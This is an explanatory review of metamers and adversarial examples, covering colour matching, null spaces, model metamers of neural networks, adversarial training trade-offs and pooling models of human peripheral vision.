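# Metamers and adversarial examples as tests of what humans and machines see as the same

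## What does it mean for a visual system to treat two images as the same?

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly, by a computed pattern of changes, so that a machine classifies them differently while a person usually does not. Metamers come from the study of colour vision and go back to Isaac Newton, while adversarial examples come from machine learning and date from 2013. Both concern which differences between images a visual system ignores and which it reacts to, and researchers now use them together to compare human vision with artificial neural networks.

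Colour is the place to start, because there the theory is simple and predicts very well which lights people will confuse.

### Colour matching

A light's spectrum is the amount of power it carries at each wavelength. Human eyes respond to wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. Newton noticed that a mixture of red and yellow light can look just like the orange in a rainbow, even though a prism separates the mixture back into red and yellow while the pure orange stays orange. Similarly, about 6 watts of green light at 540 nanometres mixed with about 25 watts of red light at 650 nanometres has the same effect on the eye's colour receptors as about 10 watts of yellow light at 580 nanometres.

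The word "metamer" is much newer than the observation. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, credit earlier scholars with tracing its perceptual meaning to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald.

In the nineteenth century the colour-matching experiment turned Newton's observation into a measurement. An observer looks at a small field with a test light in one half and a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries, in the other. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves look identical. *Colorimetry*, a handbook chapter by Brainard and Stockman, describes a version with primaries at 645, 526 and 444 nanometres. Three primaries are enough to match any test light, although for most pure spectral lights the observer has to add one of them to the test light instead of to the mixture. The experimenter records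 that primary as a negative amount. In very dim light, where the eye relies on a single type of receptor (the rods), one primary is enough.

In 1853 Hermann Grassmann published laws of colour mixture. The most useful is additivity, which means that if light W matches X, and Y matches Z, then W and Y together match X and Z together. Brainard and Stockman report that the laws hold well under extensive testing. Because of these laws, an experimenter who measures matches for 31 pure wavelengths, one every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, can calculate the match for any other light by adding up the matches for its parts. The calculation reduces the 31 numbers that describe a light to three. In *Probing sensory representations with metameric stimuli*, Simoncelli describes vision as performing a "linear projection" of the spectrum onto a three-dimensional response space.

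Three numbers are enough to specify any colour match, which suggests that the eye contains three kinds of light receptor. Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz built their theory of colour vision on that idea, but direct evidence took more than a century to arrive. In 1964, researchers published measurements of light absorption in single human cones, the receptors for daylight vision. Simoncelli says the mechanism was verified in 1987, when Baylor, Nunn and Schnapf published the sensitivity of individual primate cones to different wavelengths.

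The cones also explain why information is lost. Once a cone absorbs a photon, the effect is the same whatever the photon's wavelength; wavelength changes only the chance of absorption. A single cone can therefore respond identically to a dim light that it absorbs well and a bright light that it absorbs badly. Colour vision depends on comparing signals from three types of cone, none of which can distinguish colours alone, and any information the comparison doesn't capture is lost. Screens, film and colour printing rely on this. As Wandell (1995) points out in *Foundations of Vision*, they can give a satisfactory match without reproducing the wavelengths of the original.

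### An eye with four wavelengths and three receptors

A small invented case makes the mathematics concrete. Suppose that light comes in only four wavelengths, so that four numbers describe any light completely. Give the eye three receptors with these weights:

- receptor 1: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- receptor 2: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- receptor 3: (0, 0, 1, 1)

Each receptor multiplies the power at each wavelength by its weight and adds the results. The light (2, 3, 2, 3) gives 2 + 3 = 5 at receptor 1, 3 + 2 = 5 at receptor 2 and 2 + 3 = 5 at receptor 3. The light (3, 2, 3, 2) also gives (5, 5, 5). The two lights differ at every wavelength but are metamers for this eye.

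The difference between the two lights is (1, −1, 1, −1). Each receptor adds a 1 to a −1 and gets zero, so both lights produce the same response. Any multiple of that difference also gives zero.

The *stimulus space* is the set of all possible stimuli, here the four-dimensional space of lights. The *perceptual space* is the space of the system's responses, here three-dimensional. The *projection* maps each stimulus to a response, sending many stimuli to the same point. The *null space* is the set of all differences between stimuli that the projection maps to zero, here the multiples of (1, −1, 1, −1). If A is the table of weights, two lights p and q are metamers exactly when A(p − q) = 0, that is, when their difference lies in the null space.

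Two lights can be physically very different and still match. Moving from (2, 3, 2, 3) as far as possible each way along the null direction, without letting the power at any wavelength fall below zero, gives (5, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 5). These lights have no wavelength in common, but this eye cannot tell them apart because both produce the responses (5, 5, 5). It can detect a much smaller change. Adding one unit of power at the first wavelength turns (2, 3, 2, 3) into (3, 3, 2, 3) and changes the responses to (6, 5, 5). Physical distance is therefore a poor guide to perceptual distance, and this fact underlies much of the comparison between human and machine vision.

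The difference between two metamers cannot itself be a light, because it always has negative power somewhere in the spectrum, as Wandell (2015) notes in a set of lecture slides. As in the small example, no receptor has a negative weight, so adding light can only raise responses, and cancelling that increase requires removing light elsewhere in the spectrum. For a real spectrum sampled at 31 wavelengths and an eye with three cone types, the null space has 31 − 3 = 28 dimensions, which means there are 28 independent ways to alter the spectrum without changing any of the three cone responses.

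Matching experiments recover the null space, but they don't determine the sensitivity of each receptor. Suppose the three receptors were replaced with three others, whose outputs are the old first response, the sum of the first two, and the sum of all three. The old responses could be recovered by subtraction, so the new eye would have exactly the same metamers. Wandell's slides state the general rule that any invertible linear transformation of the responses predicts the same matches. This is how nineteenth-century scientists could be right about the number of receptor types without knowing the sensitivity of any of them.

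To determine the cones' sensitivities, later researchers also studied people who lack one cone type. In the example, removing receptor 3 makes (2, 3, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 2, 0) indistinguishable, since both give (5, 5) at the remaining receptors. Every match that held before still holds. Brainard and Stockman report that people missing a cone type likewise accept all the matches that people with normal colour vision set, and some others. Whether two lights are metamers therefore depends on the observer, and even among people with normal colour vision, matches vary a little with the pigments in the lens and retina.

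The projection predicts which lights will look identical but, as Broderick and colleagues point out, it does not predict how easily people will tell apart two lights that do not match. Researchers are still working on that problem.

### From lights to images

An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel (or three, if it is in colour), so it is also a point in a stimulus space. Broderick and colleagues used greyscale photographs of 2,048 by 2,600 pixels, so their stimulus space has more than five million dimensions. The perceptual space might consist of the responses of cells in the retina, neurons in the visual cortex, or units in one layer of an artificial network.

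The mapping from images to the perceptual space is rarely linear, so the images that share a point in that space usually form curved surfaces, and no single null space describes them all. The idea of a null space still applies locally. At any given image, a small step in some directions leaves the response unchanged (an *invariance*), while a step of the same length in other directions changes it a great deal (a high *sensitivity*).

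Color matches stay linear despite some nonlinearity in the cones' responses. A cone's electrical response levels off in strong light, so it is not proportional to the light absorbed. But the response always rises with absorption, so equal responses in a given cone still mean equal absorption. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *Color vision*, which follow Wandell's book, work through this case.

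The other complication is that two images can be the same at one stage of vision and different at another, so a claim that a system treats them as the same is incomplete unless it specifies the stage. Information lost at an early stage cannot be recovered later, a principle known as the data-processing inequality. If two lights produce identical cone responses, nothing in the brain can distinguish them. But a later stage can discard a difference that the cones registered. Broderick and colleagues therefore depict metamers as nested sets, with the metamers of each early stage contained in the larger sets of the stages after it. They add that feedback between brain areas is compatible with the principle, as long as it brings no new information about the stimulus.

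### Indistinguishable, or merely in the same category

Two photographs of different dogs are the same in that both show a dog, but people can easily tell them apart. Experiments on people use both senses of "same", and each sense needs a different task.

A *discrimination task* tests whether people can tell stimuli apart. Asking "same or different?" gives unreliable answers, since some people say "different" at the slightest doubt and others wait until they are certain. Experimenters therefore prefer questions with a right answer. In the ABX task, a participant sees image A, then image B, then an image X that repeats one of them, and says which one X matches. Someone who cannot distinguish A from B will be right half the time by guessing. Broderick and colleagues instead showed participants two displays for 200 milliseconds each, with a half-second gap between them. A vertical bar divided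 each display in two, and one half changed between the displays. Participants said which half had changed, so guessing would again be right half the time.

In such experiments, two images count as metamers if participants can tell them apart no better than chance. This definition is looser than the mathematical one because human responses are noisy, so participants will also fail to distinguish images whose responses differ very slightly. Memory also affects performance. People cannot distinguish two typical samples of fine white noise, the speckle of an untuned television, and Broderick and colleagues leave open whether some failures to distinguish synthetic images arise early in vision or as late as memory. A discrimination task measures the performance of the whole person under particular conditions of size, timing and gaze.

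Colour matching doesn't measure appearance either. A coloured border around the two halves of a match may change the hue of both, but they still match to a good approximation.

In a *recognition task*, the participant identifies a picture by picking a category, such as dog, chair or truck, from a list. A random guess is right half the time with two categories and one time in sixteen with sixteen. The list also affects the result by limiting the possible answers. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had participants choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, and acknowledged that participants who saw something else could not report it.

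If a person cannot tell two images apart, that person has no basis for putting them in different categories, but images in the same category may look nothing alike. Suppose the four-wavelength eye classifies a light as "bright" if its three responses add up to more than 12, and "dim" otherwise. The lights (2, 3, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 2, 3) produce responses that total 15 and 16, so both are bright, even though the eye can tell them apart.

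### Altering an image to change a network's answer

An image-classifying network turns pixel values into a probability for each class on a fixed list. It does this in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The resulting numbers are the network's *activations* at that layer. To train the network, a computer runs labelled images through it, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this step many times, a process called gradient descent, produces a working classifier.

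The same procedure can change the image while the weights stay fixed. The experimenter calculates how the output would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker, then gradually adjusts the pixels towards a chosen goal. One possible goal is to reproduce the activations that a reference image causes at a particular layer. The result is a *model metamer*, an image that can differ greatly from the reference in its pixels but is equivalent to it at that layer. Broderick and colleagues made metamers of their much simpler models of human vision in this way, starting from white noise or an unrelated photograph.

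The search can also aim to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the standard method, described by Veerabadran and colleagues, it starts with a trained classifier and a picture that the classifier gets right. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class, while a targeted attack raises the probability of a particular wrong class. Both limit how far the picture can move from the original. An image whose classification is changed by a small, optimised perturbation is an *adversarial example*. Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated adversarial examples in 2013. In Veerabadran and colleagues' illustrations, a network's answer switches from bear to truck, or from elephant to clock, while a casual viewer sees the same animal with perhaps a little noise on top.

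The bright-or-dim rule shows how such a small change can matter. Adding up the three receptor responses gives the four wavelengths the weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. The light (2, 2, 2, 1.9) scores 11.9 and counts as dim. Raising the power at every wavelength by just 0.02 adds 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 to the score, which becomes 12.02, so the light counts as bright. Changing every wavelength of the original light by 1.9 along the null direction gives (3.9, 0.1, 3.9, 0), which still scores 11.9, although this change is 95 times as large at every wavelength. The weights (1, 2, 2, 1) are the gradient of the score, and gradient descent uses the gradient to find a direction that changes the score. Small changes to four inputs add up to very little, but they can add up to much more across the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, a common input size for networks.

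The limit on the size of the change is the *perturbation budget*, and researchers measure it in two main ways. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 2 allows every value to move up or down by at most 2. The L2 measure is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The two measures can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Changing all 150,528 values by 2 gives an L-infinity size of 2 and an L2 size of about 776, while changing one value by 255 gives 255 on both measures. A result obtained under one kind of budget therefore does not necessarily hold under the other.

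Neither measure shows whether people can see the change. Veerabadran and colleagues used L-infinity budgets from 2 to 16 in most of their experiments and 32 in one, and they acknowledge that such a limit does not stop people from detecting the change. A well-chosen limit preserves most of the evidence for the original category. An adversarial example is thus "the same" as its original by the recognition standard, but it may fail the discrimination standard completely. For example, a person can immediately notice the grain in the altered elephant picture and still call it an elephant.

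*Adversarial training* is the most direct attempt to make networks behave likewise. For each training image, the procedure first searches within the budget for the perturbation that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct label to the perturbed image. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of

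max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), taken over all perturbations δ no larger than ε,

where f is the network, L is the error and ε is the budget. Every step of training now contains a small attack, which makes the process a good deal slower. A network that keeps its classification under small perturbations, usually because of such training, is a *robust network*. Its robustness is relative to the budget: training against changes of up to 4 in any pixel value promises little about changes of 16, or about a few large changes that an L2 budget would allow. The procedure also keeps each image's old label throughout, on the assumption that no change within the budget could alter what a person would say the picture shows.

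## What can metamers and adversarial examples each show about two systems?

A network and a person each treat too many images as the same for anyone to list, so experimenters have to sample. With a model metamer, they start from a difference that the network ignores and check whether people ignore it too. With an adversarial example, they start from a difference that doesn't change people's answer and check whether it changes the network's.

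### Four sets of images

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, set out the logic with four sets of images, all defined relative to one reference image. If the reference is a photograph of a dog, the sets are:

- human metamers, the images that people cannot tell from the photograph;
- the images that people put in the same category, "dog";
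- model metamers, the images that produce the same activations as the photograph at a chosen stage of the model;
- the images that the model puts in the category "dog".

For both humans and models, the set of metamers lies inside the system's own category. The experimenter wants to know how the two human sets overlap with the two model sets.

An unrecognisable model metamer of a dog photograph produces exactly the same response in the network as the photograph does, but people see no dog in it. The network therefore has an invariance that people lack. An adversarial example, in the strict sense that Feather and colleagues use, is a human metamer of the photograph, meaning that people cannot tell the two apart. The network still classifies it differently, so it has a sensitivity that people lack. Many published adversarial examples are visibly altered and meet only the looser standard that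 people still put the image in its original category.

A model passes the metamer test if people put all its metamers in the same category as the original stimulus. It is adversarially robust if it also keeps the original's category for every stimulus that people can't tell apart from the original. A model can pass either test without passing the other. Feather and colleagues found two modified networks that were about equally robust, although people recognised the metamers of one far more often.

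In the metamer experiments, people had to recognise the metamers, not tell them from the originals. Most networks learn a single task, such as naming objects, whereas a person comparing two images can use any difference their visual system detects, including details that don't matter for naming. A network could therefore share all the human invariances for naming objects and still fail a discrimination task. It is more damaging to a model if people can't recognise its metamers. Someone who sees no dog in a metamer can certainly tell it from a photograph of a dog, so the model would fail the discrimination task as well.

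### A linear case

Suppose an image consists of three numbers, (x1, x2, x3), and a person registers only the first two. The reference image is (2, 3, 4), so the person's response is (2, 3). Changing x3 doesn't change this response, so the person's null space is the multiples of (0, 0, 1).

A model that keeps x1 and x3 fails both tests. The image (2, 9, 4) is one of its metamers because it gives the same response as the reference, (2, 4), but it changes the person's response from (2, 3) to (2, 9). The image (2, 3, 5) looks the same as the reference to the person but changes the model's response from (2, 4) to (2, 5).

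A model that keeps all three numbers passes the metamer test, because its only metamer of the reference is the reference itself. It fails the adversarial test, because (2, 3, 5) changes its response but looks the same as the reference to the person. A model that keeps only x1 passes the adversarial test, since no change that is invisible to the person can affect it. It fails the metamer test, since (2, 9, 4) is a metamer for the model but not for the person.

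The general rule concerns which null space contains the other. Write N(model) and N(person) for the two null spaces. Then

- the model passes the metamer test when N(model) ⊆ N(person);
- the model passes the adversarial test when N(person) ⊆ N(model).

The first condition holds exactly when someone could work out the person's response from the model's alone. For the model that keeps all three numbers, they would do this by dropping the third. The second condition holds exactly when someone could work out the model's response from the person's alone.

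Both conditions are necessary for a model to have the person's invariances, but each is easy to meet alone. As Feather and colleagues acknowledge, a model that copies its input passes the metamer test but explains nothing about perception. A model that gives the same response to every image passes the adversarial test. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) use this constant model in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* to show that sharing invariances is not symmetric. The constant model shares every invariance of any other model, but a model that responds differently to different images does not share all of the constant model's invariances.

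A model that passes both tests has exactly the same metamers as the person but, as with colour matching, may still differ in sensitivity. For example, a model whose responses are x1 and 1,000 times x2 reacts far more strongly to changes in x2 than the person does.

Real tests are weaker than the rule because they use categories and a limited sample of images. Suppose the person calls an image "bright" when x1 + x2 is more than 4. The reference scores 5, so it is bright. The model that keeps x1 and x3 has the metamer (2, 9, 4), which scores 11 and is also bright, so a recognition task with that image would not reveal the model's fault. The metamer (2, 0, 4) would reveal it, because it scores 2 and is dim. Feather and colleagues started their searches from white noise to sample widely without favouring any category, but they note that nothing guarantees an even sample.

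Experiments by Nanda and colleagues, who compared networks with each other, show how much the choice of sample can matter. They used ResNet18, a standard design with 18 layers, trained on small photographs in ten classes. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched from a random start for an image that one network represented almost identically. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly a second network represented the photograph and the new image. Two ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored 0.61 or 0.56, depending on which network was used to make the images, although a standard comparison of their responses to unaltered photographs gave 0.97. Two adversarially trained networks scored 0.93 and 0.94. When the researchers changed the search to also push the second network's response as far as possible from its response to the photograph, every score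 fell below 0.1, including those of the adversarially trained pair. High scores on metamers found from random starts therefore don't rule out low scores on other metamers of the same photographs.

### From one stage to the next

If two images are metamers at one stage of a system, they are also metamers at every later stage, which follows from the data-processing inequality. In a linear example, the first stage applies a table of weights, A, to the image, and the second applies another table, B, to the result. If images p and q give the same result at the first stage, then Ap = Aq, so BAp = BAq, and the second stage cannot distinguish them. The second stage can also give the same result for images that differed at the first. For example, if the first stage keeps only the first two of an image's three values and the second adds them, the images (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 4) give (2, 3) and (1, 4)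 at the first stage but both give 5 at the second. The same argument holds for nonlinear stages, as long as the later stage has no other source of information about the image.

Many networks don't meet that condition at every stage. They have residual connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, so two images could match within one branch while the residual connection carried a difference forward. Feather and colleagues therefore made metamers only at stages where all the branches rejoin. Their matches were approximate, because gradient descent rarely reaches exact equality. They accepted an image as a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the reference's than those of randomly paired natural stimuli on three measures, and the model put it in the same class as the reference.

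Each stage of a model keeps the metamers of the stage before it and can only add more, which makes the metamer test useful for finding where the model starts to differ from people. If people recognise the metamers of the early stages but not those of a later one, then by that later stage the model has discarded something that people use.

Changing how much information a model discards does not necessarily make its metamers match those of humans. The models of human vision that Broderick and colleagues tested average image features over regions, and larger regions produce larger sets of metamers. If such a model averages the wrong features, regions small enough to make all its metamers human metamers will exclude some human metamers. Enlarging the regions enough to include those will also add images that people can tell apart.

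### Networks that ignore too much

Most early work on adversarial examples treated excessive sensitivity as the fault to correct. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that networks are also too invariant, and demonstrated this directly.

They built a network that loses no information until its last step. Every stage is invertible, so the network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 1,000 of those numbers served as the scores for 1,000 classes, and the classifier ignored the rest. The researchers could combine the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then run the network backwards to produce an image that looked like the second but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They could do this with almost any image content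 and any set of scores.

The network's accuracy was within the normal range for its time. It got 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images wrong, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet50. The researchers also used gradient descent to produce the same failure, with approximately matching scores, in ResNet152, a conventionally designed network. Feather and colleagues later found unrecognisable metamers in the late stages of ten other networks.

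These hybrid images count as failures of both kinds. Compared with the first image, the content has changed but the network's scores have not, which is excessive invariance. Compared with the second, the content is roughly the same but the network's answer has changed, which is excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of failure differ only in the choice of reference if there is no limit on the size of the change. An image that a person and a classifier label differently can be an example of either. The two tests differ because the adversarial test limits the size or visibility of the change, while the metamer test requires matching activations.

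Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training a classifier. Once a few features are enough to predict the labels of the training images, minimising this measure doesn't require the network to use any others. To test this, they added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position gave away the digit. A ResNet learned to label the training pictures without error, but got 73.8% of the test pictures wrong when the extra pixel was absent. They then changed the training to penalise any information about the class in the numbers that the classifier disregards, which reduced the invertible network's error on the same test from 57% to 35%.

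### The trade-off with robustness

Training a network to withstand small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

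A perturbation budget limits distance in pixel values, which is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. In one of the paper's illustrations, a change with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. No choice of budget rules out both too much sensitivity and too much invariance. Let ε* be the length of the smallest change to the goldfinch photograph that would make people label it differently. A network trained with a budget smaller than ε* may be too sensitive, mislabeling images that are farther away than ε* but still show a goldfinch. If a network gives the same label after every change within a budget larger than ε*, it is too invariant, because it will call at least one image of something else a goldfinch.

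The dilemma would disappear given a distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Their experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The researchers changed each pixel by at most 0.4, trying to turn one digit into another, and 40 people labelled the results. An automatic method changed the label people gave in 37% of cases, while one researcher's alterations by hand in an image editor changed it in 88%. The researchers then tested a classifier on the altered digits. It came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of this size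 could move it from the correct label. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63%. On the handmade ones, it matched on 12%. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label, which people no longer gave to many of the altered digits.

Adversarial training caused a similar problem. When changes of up to 0.3 led people to read a digit differently, an ordinary network gave their new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained on changes up to the same limit never gave it.

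These perturbations are very large. A change of 0.4 corresponds to 102 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues mostly used budgets from 2 to 16 on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only vision task on which networks could withstand large changes. Even networks trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes of content. The data partly explain this vulnerability. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 and survives changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with whether a shape is an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

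The trade-off applies to a network's final answers, but not necessarily to its internal activations. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training had the opposite effect on these activations, making it harder to find images that people label differently but that have nearly the same class scores. Feather and colleagues also found that adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. The same training can therefore extend a network's category too far around each training image while bringing the network's metamers closer to what people accept.

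### When "looks the same" breaks down along a chain

In the projection picture, two images either share a response or do not. Sharing a response is transitive, so if A and B share a response, and B and C do too, then A and C also share it. The stimulus space therefore divides into non-overlapping sets of metamers.

Indistinguishability, as experimenters measure it, is often not transitive. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people notice is a fixed proportion of the starting level. If that proportion is 10%, a person cannot tell a light of 100 units from one of 108, or 108 from 116, but can tell 100 from 116. Each light has its own neighbourhood of lights that look the same as it does, and these neighbourhoods overlap, so they cannot be described as separate tiles.

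*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) builds a theory of adversarial examples on this point. Doppelgängers are different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, and they are adversarial if a classifier gives them different labels. For example, the network MobileNetV2 labels one cat picture "Persian" and another "tabby", though most people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

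Suppose a classifier calls lights below 110 units dim and all others bright. Then lights of 108 and 112 units are adversarial doppelgängers, because they look the same but get different labels. Moving the boundary produces another such pair, because a chain of doppelgängers links any two lights on a continuous range. If the ends of the chain have different labels, the label must change between two neighboring lights that look the same. Training cannot prevent this. Kamberov considers a classification problem well defined only if the stimuli fall into at least as many unconnected groups as there are labels.

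By that standard, sorting photographs may often be ill defined. If an artist could morph a cat into a dog in steps too small to see, any classifier that labelled every image along the way "cat" or "dog" would have an adversarial pair somewhere, and so would a person who labelled each image consistently. The existence of such a pair alone is then not evidence of a fault in the machine. A pair very close to an ordinary photograph that people confidently label "cat" is much better evidence.

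Kamberov also replaces pixel distance with a perceptual metric that counts steps along chains. If the shortest chain between two stimuli has n steps, their distance is n/(1 + n). Doppelgängers are one step apart, so their distance is 1/2. The lights of 100 and 116 units are two steps apart, so their distance is 2/3. Stimuli that no chain connects are at a distance of 1. Under this metric, the nearest neighbours of a stimulus are always its doppelgängers, however much their pixels differ. But calculating the metric requires knowing which pairs of stimuli people can tell apart. Weber's law predicts this for simple quantities such as the strength of a light, but nothing comparable exists for photographs.

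For well-defined problems, Kamberov proves that accuracy and robustness to doppelgängers need not conflict. Suppose each stimulus's doppelgängers make up at least 1% of its class, and a classifier labels more than 99% of each class correctly. If it mislabels a stimulus, it must label at least one of that stimulus's doppelgängers correctly, because it makes too few errors to mislabel them all. Every error therefore belongs to an adversarial pair, so removing all such pairs removes all errors. For photographs, an image's doppelgängers are probably a minute fraction of its class, so the accuracy required would be extremely high.

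According to Kamberov, producing the same activations is a transitive relation, but human indistinguishability often is not. This difference depends on comparing exact equality in networks with a threshold in people, and in practice experimenters use a threshold for networks too. Nanda and colleagues count two images as equivalent when a network's responses to them differ by no more than a small fraction. If that fraction were 10%, images with responses of 100 and 108 would count as equivalent, as would images with responses of 108 and 116, but images with responses of 100 and 116 would not.

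Human matches can also be transitive if the experimenter defines them suitably. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021), a mathematical work on deriving distances from people's judgements, defines a match as a point of subjective equality, the stimulus in one place that looks equal to a given stimulus in another. It proves that no chain of such matches can end in a mismatch under two conditions, one of which is that every stimulus has mutual matches in all the other places. An observer who adjusts three primaries until they match a test light is looking for such a point, which is a stricter criterion than accepting any mixture whose difference from the light goes unnoticed.

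Experiments that rely on failures to discriminate have no such guarantee. Lights of 92 and 108 units both look the same as one of 100, but a person can tell the 92 from the 108. Likewise, people may be able to tell apart two synthetic images that each pass for the same photograph, and the only way to find out is to show people the two images together.

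## What have metamers shown about human peripheral vision?

Researchers studying peripheral vision have compared synthetic images with each other and with the original photograph. In one experiment, the results of the two comparisons differed by a factor of four.

People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, which falls on a small part of the retina called the fovea. Vision scientists measure distance from the centre of gaze, or *eccentricity*, in degrees of visual angle. A thumb held at arm's length is about two degrees wide. Acuity falls as eccentricity rises. Peripheral vision is also subject to *crowding*, in which a letter that a person can read on its own out of the corner of the eye becomes unreadable when other letters are close to it. Neighbours interfere when they are within roughly half the letter's eccentricity, a rule of thumb called Bouma's law. For a letter 10 degrees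 from the centre of gaze, that distance is about 5 degrees.

Neurons in the visual cortex follow a similar pattern. Each responds to a limited patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and the diameter of these fields grows roughly in proportion to eccentricity. Receptive fields also get larger from one cortical area to the next, from V1, the first to receive signals from the eyes, through V2 to V4. Each area therefore has its own typical ratio of receptive field diameter to eccentricity.

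### Averaging in windows that grow

A pooling model measures some feature at every point of an image, averages the measurements within overlapping windows, and keeps only the averages. One number, the *scaling*, sets the size of all the windows. It is a window's diameter divided by its eccentricity, which is its distance from the centre of gaze. With a scaling of 0.1, windows are 1 degree across at an eccentricity of 10 degrees and 2 degrees across at 20 degrees.

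Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness (2, 4, 6, 8), and the feature is brightness itself. A window covering all four pixels keeps only their average, 5, so (4, 6, 6, 4) and (8, 6, 4, 2) are both metamers of the original row. Two windows of two pixels each keep two averages, 3 and 7. Those two rows no longer match, but (4, 2, 8, 6) does. Larger windows allow more metamers, and with one-pixel windows only the original row matches.

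Averaging brightness is a linear projection, like the eye's treatment of spectra, and its null space contains every change that adds up to zero within each window. Other features make the model nonlinear. *Spectral energy* measures how much striped pattern of a given width and orientation a region contains. The model applies a pair of filters tuned to that pattern, squares their outputs and adds the squares. The sum reflects how strong the stripes are but not exactly where the light and dark bars are. Texture statistics also measure how the outputs of different filters vary together, which helps to distinguish a sharp edge from a jumble of unrelated stripes.

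To make a metamer, the experimenter adjusts another image, usually white noise, by gradient descent until its averages match those of a photograph. Suppose the starting row of pixels is (1, 3, 3, 1) and the model has one four-pixel window. The row's average is 2 and the target average is 5. All four pixels count equally towards the average, so gradient descent raises each by 3, giving (4, 6, 6, 4). The new row keeps the starting row's differences between pixels.

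At a very small scaling, the synthetic image is almost identical to the photograph and nobody can tell them apart, but at a large scaling the difference is usually obvious. The *critical scaling* is the largest value at which all the model's metamers are also human metamers. If the model averages the right feature, this value is an estimate of the size of the area over which human vision averages that feature.

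Experimenters test people at several scalings and fit a curve to the results. Freeman and Simoncelli, whose 2011 experiment comes next, derived a curve that later researchers also used. Broderick and colleagues write it as

d′ = α(1 − s_c²/s²) when s is greater than s_c, and d′ = 0 otherwise.

Here s is the scaling used to make the images and s_c is the critical scaling. The measure d′ is how well people discriminate, expressed as the difference between two internal responses relative to their noise. The scalings are squared because a window's area grows with the square of its scaling. If the viewer's own windows have the scaling s_c, one model window covers about n = s²/s_c² of them. The model fixes only the average over those n windows, which leaves n − 1 values free to vary, a fraction 1 − 1/n of the total. The constant α is the value d′ approaches as the windows become very large. With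 s_c = 0.06 and α = 4, a person performs at chance up to a scaling of 0.06 and reaches d′ = 2 at about 0.085, which means 79% correct in Broderick and colleagues' task.

### A link to one area of the brain

Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli used this method in 2011 with a model that pooled texture statistics. Four observers did the ABX task with pairs of synthetic images made from the same photograph. The synthetic images were identical to the photograph near the centre of gaze, but towards the edges objects were scrambled into fragments. In one image, a woman's face disappeared into the spray of a fountain. Observers who kept their gaze on the centre could not tell the synthetic images apart at scalings up to about 0.48. When the model pooled only spectral energy, the critical scaling was about 0.26.

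Freeman and Simoncelli compared these figures with receptive fields measured in monkeys, for which the ratio of diameter to eccentricity averaged 0.21 in V1, 0.46 in V2 and 0.84 in V4. The energy model's figure was close to the ratio for V1, where neurons respond to oriented stripes. The texture model's figure was close to the ratio for V2, and they inferred that the information this model discards is lost there. The inference was attractive because behaviour alone seemed to reveal something about the physiology, as with colour matching and the cones.

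Observers did better in two control experiments, one that showed each image for 400 milliseconds instead of 200 and one that added an arrow pointing to the region where the images differed most. In both, α tended to rise but the critical scaling did not change significantly, which supports the idea that receptive field size sets the limit. The texture figure also agreed with Bouma's law, so later writers took the experiment as evidence of a link between receptive fields, crowding and what people experience when they look at a scene.

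### Comparing with the original photograph

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, pointed out that Freeman and Simoncelli's observers had never seen the original photographs. Failing to tell two synthetic images apart may mean very little, since two samples of white noise also look alike but no one would mistake either for a landscape. The photograph is also one of the model's own metamers, because it matches its own averages. If people can tell it from a synthetic version at a given scaling, that scaling is therefore above the critical one, even if they cannot tell two synthetic images apart. An earlier abstract, *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited*, also argued for testing against real scenes and objected that the ABX task relies on working memory.

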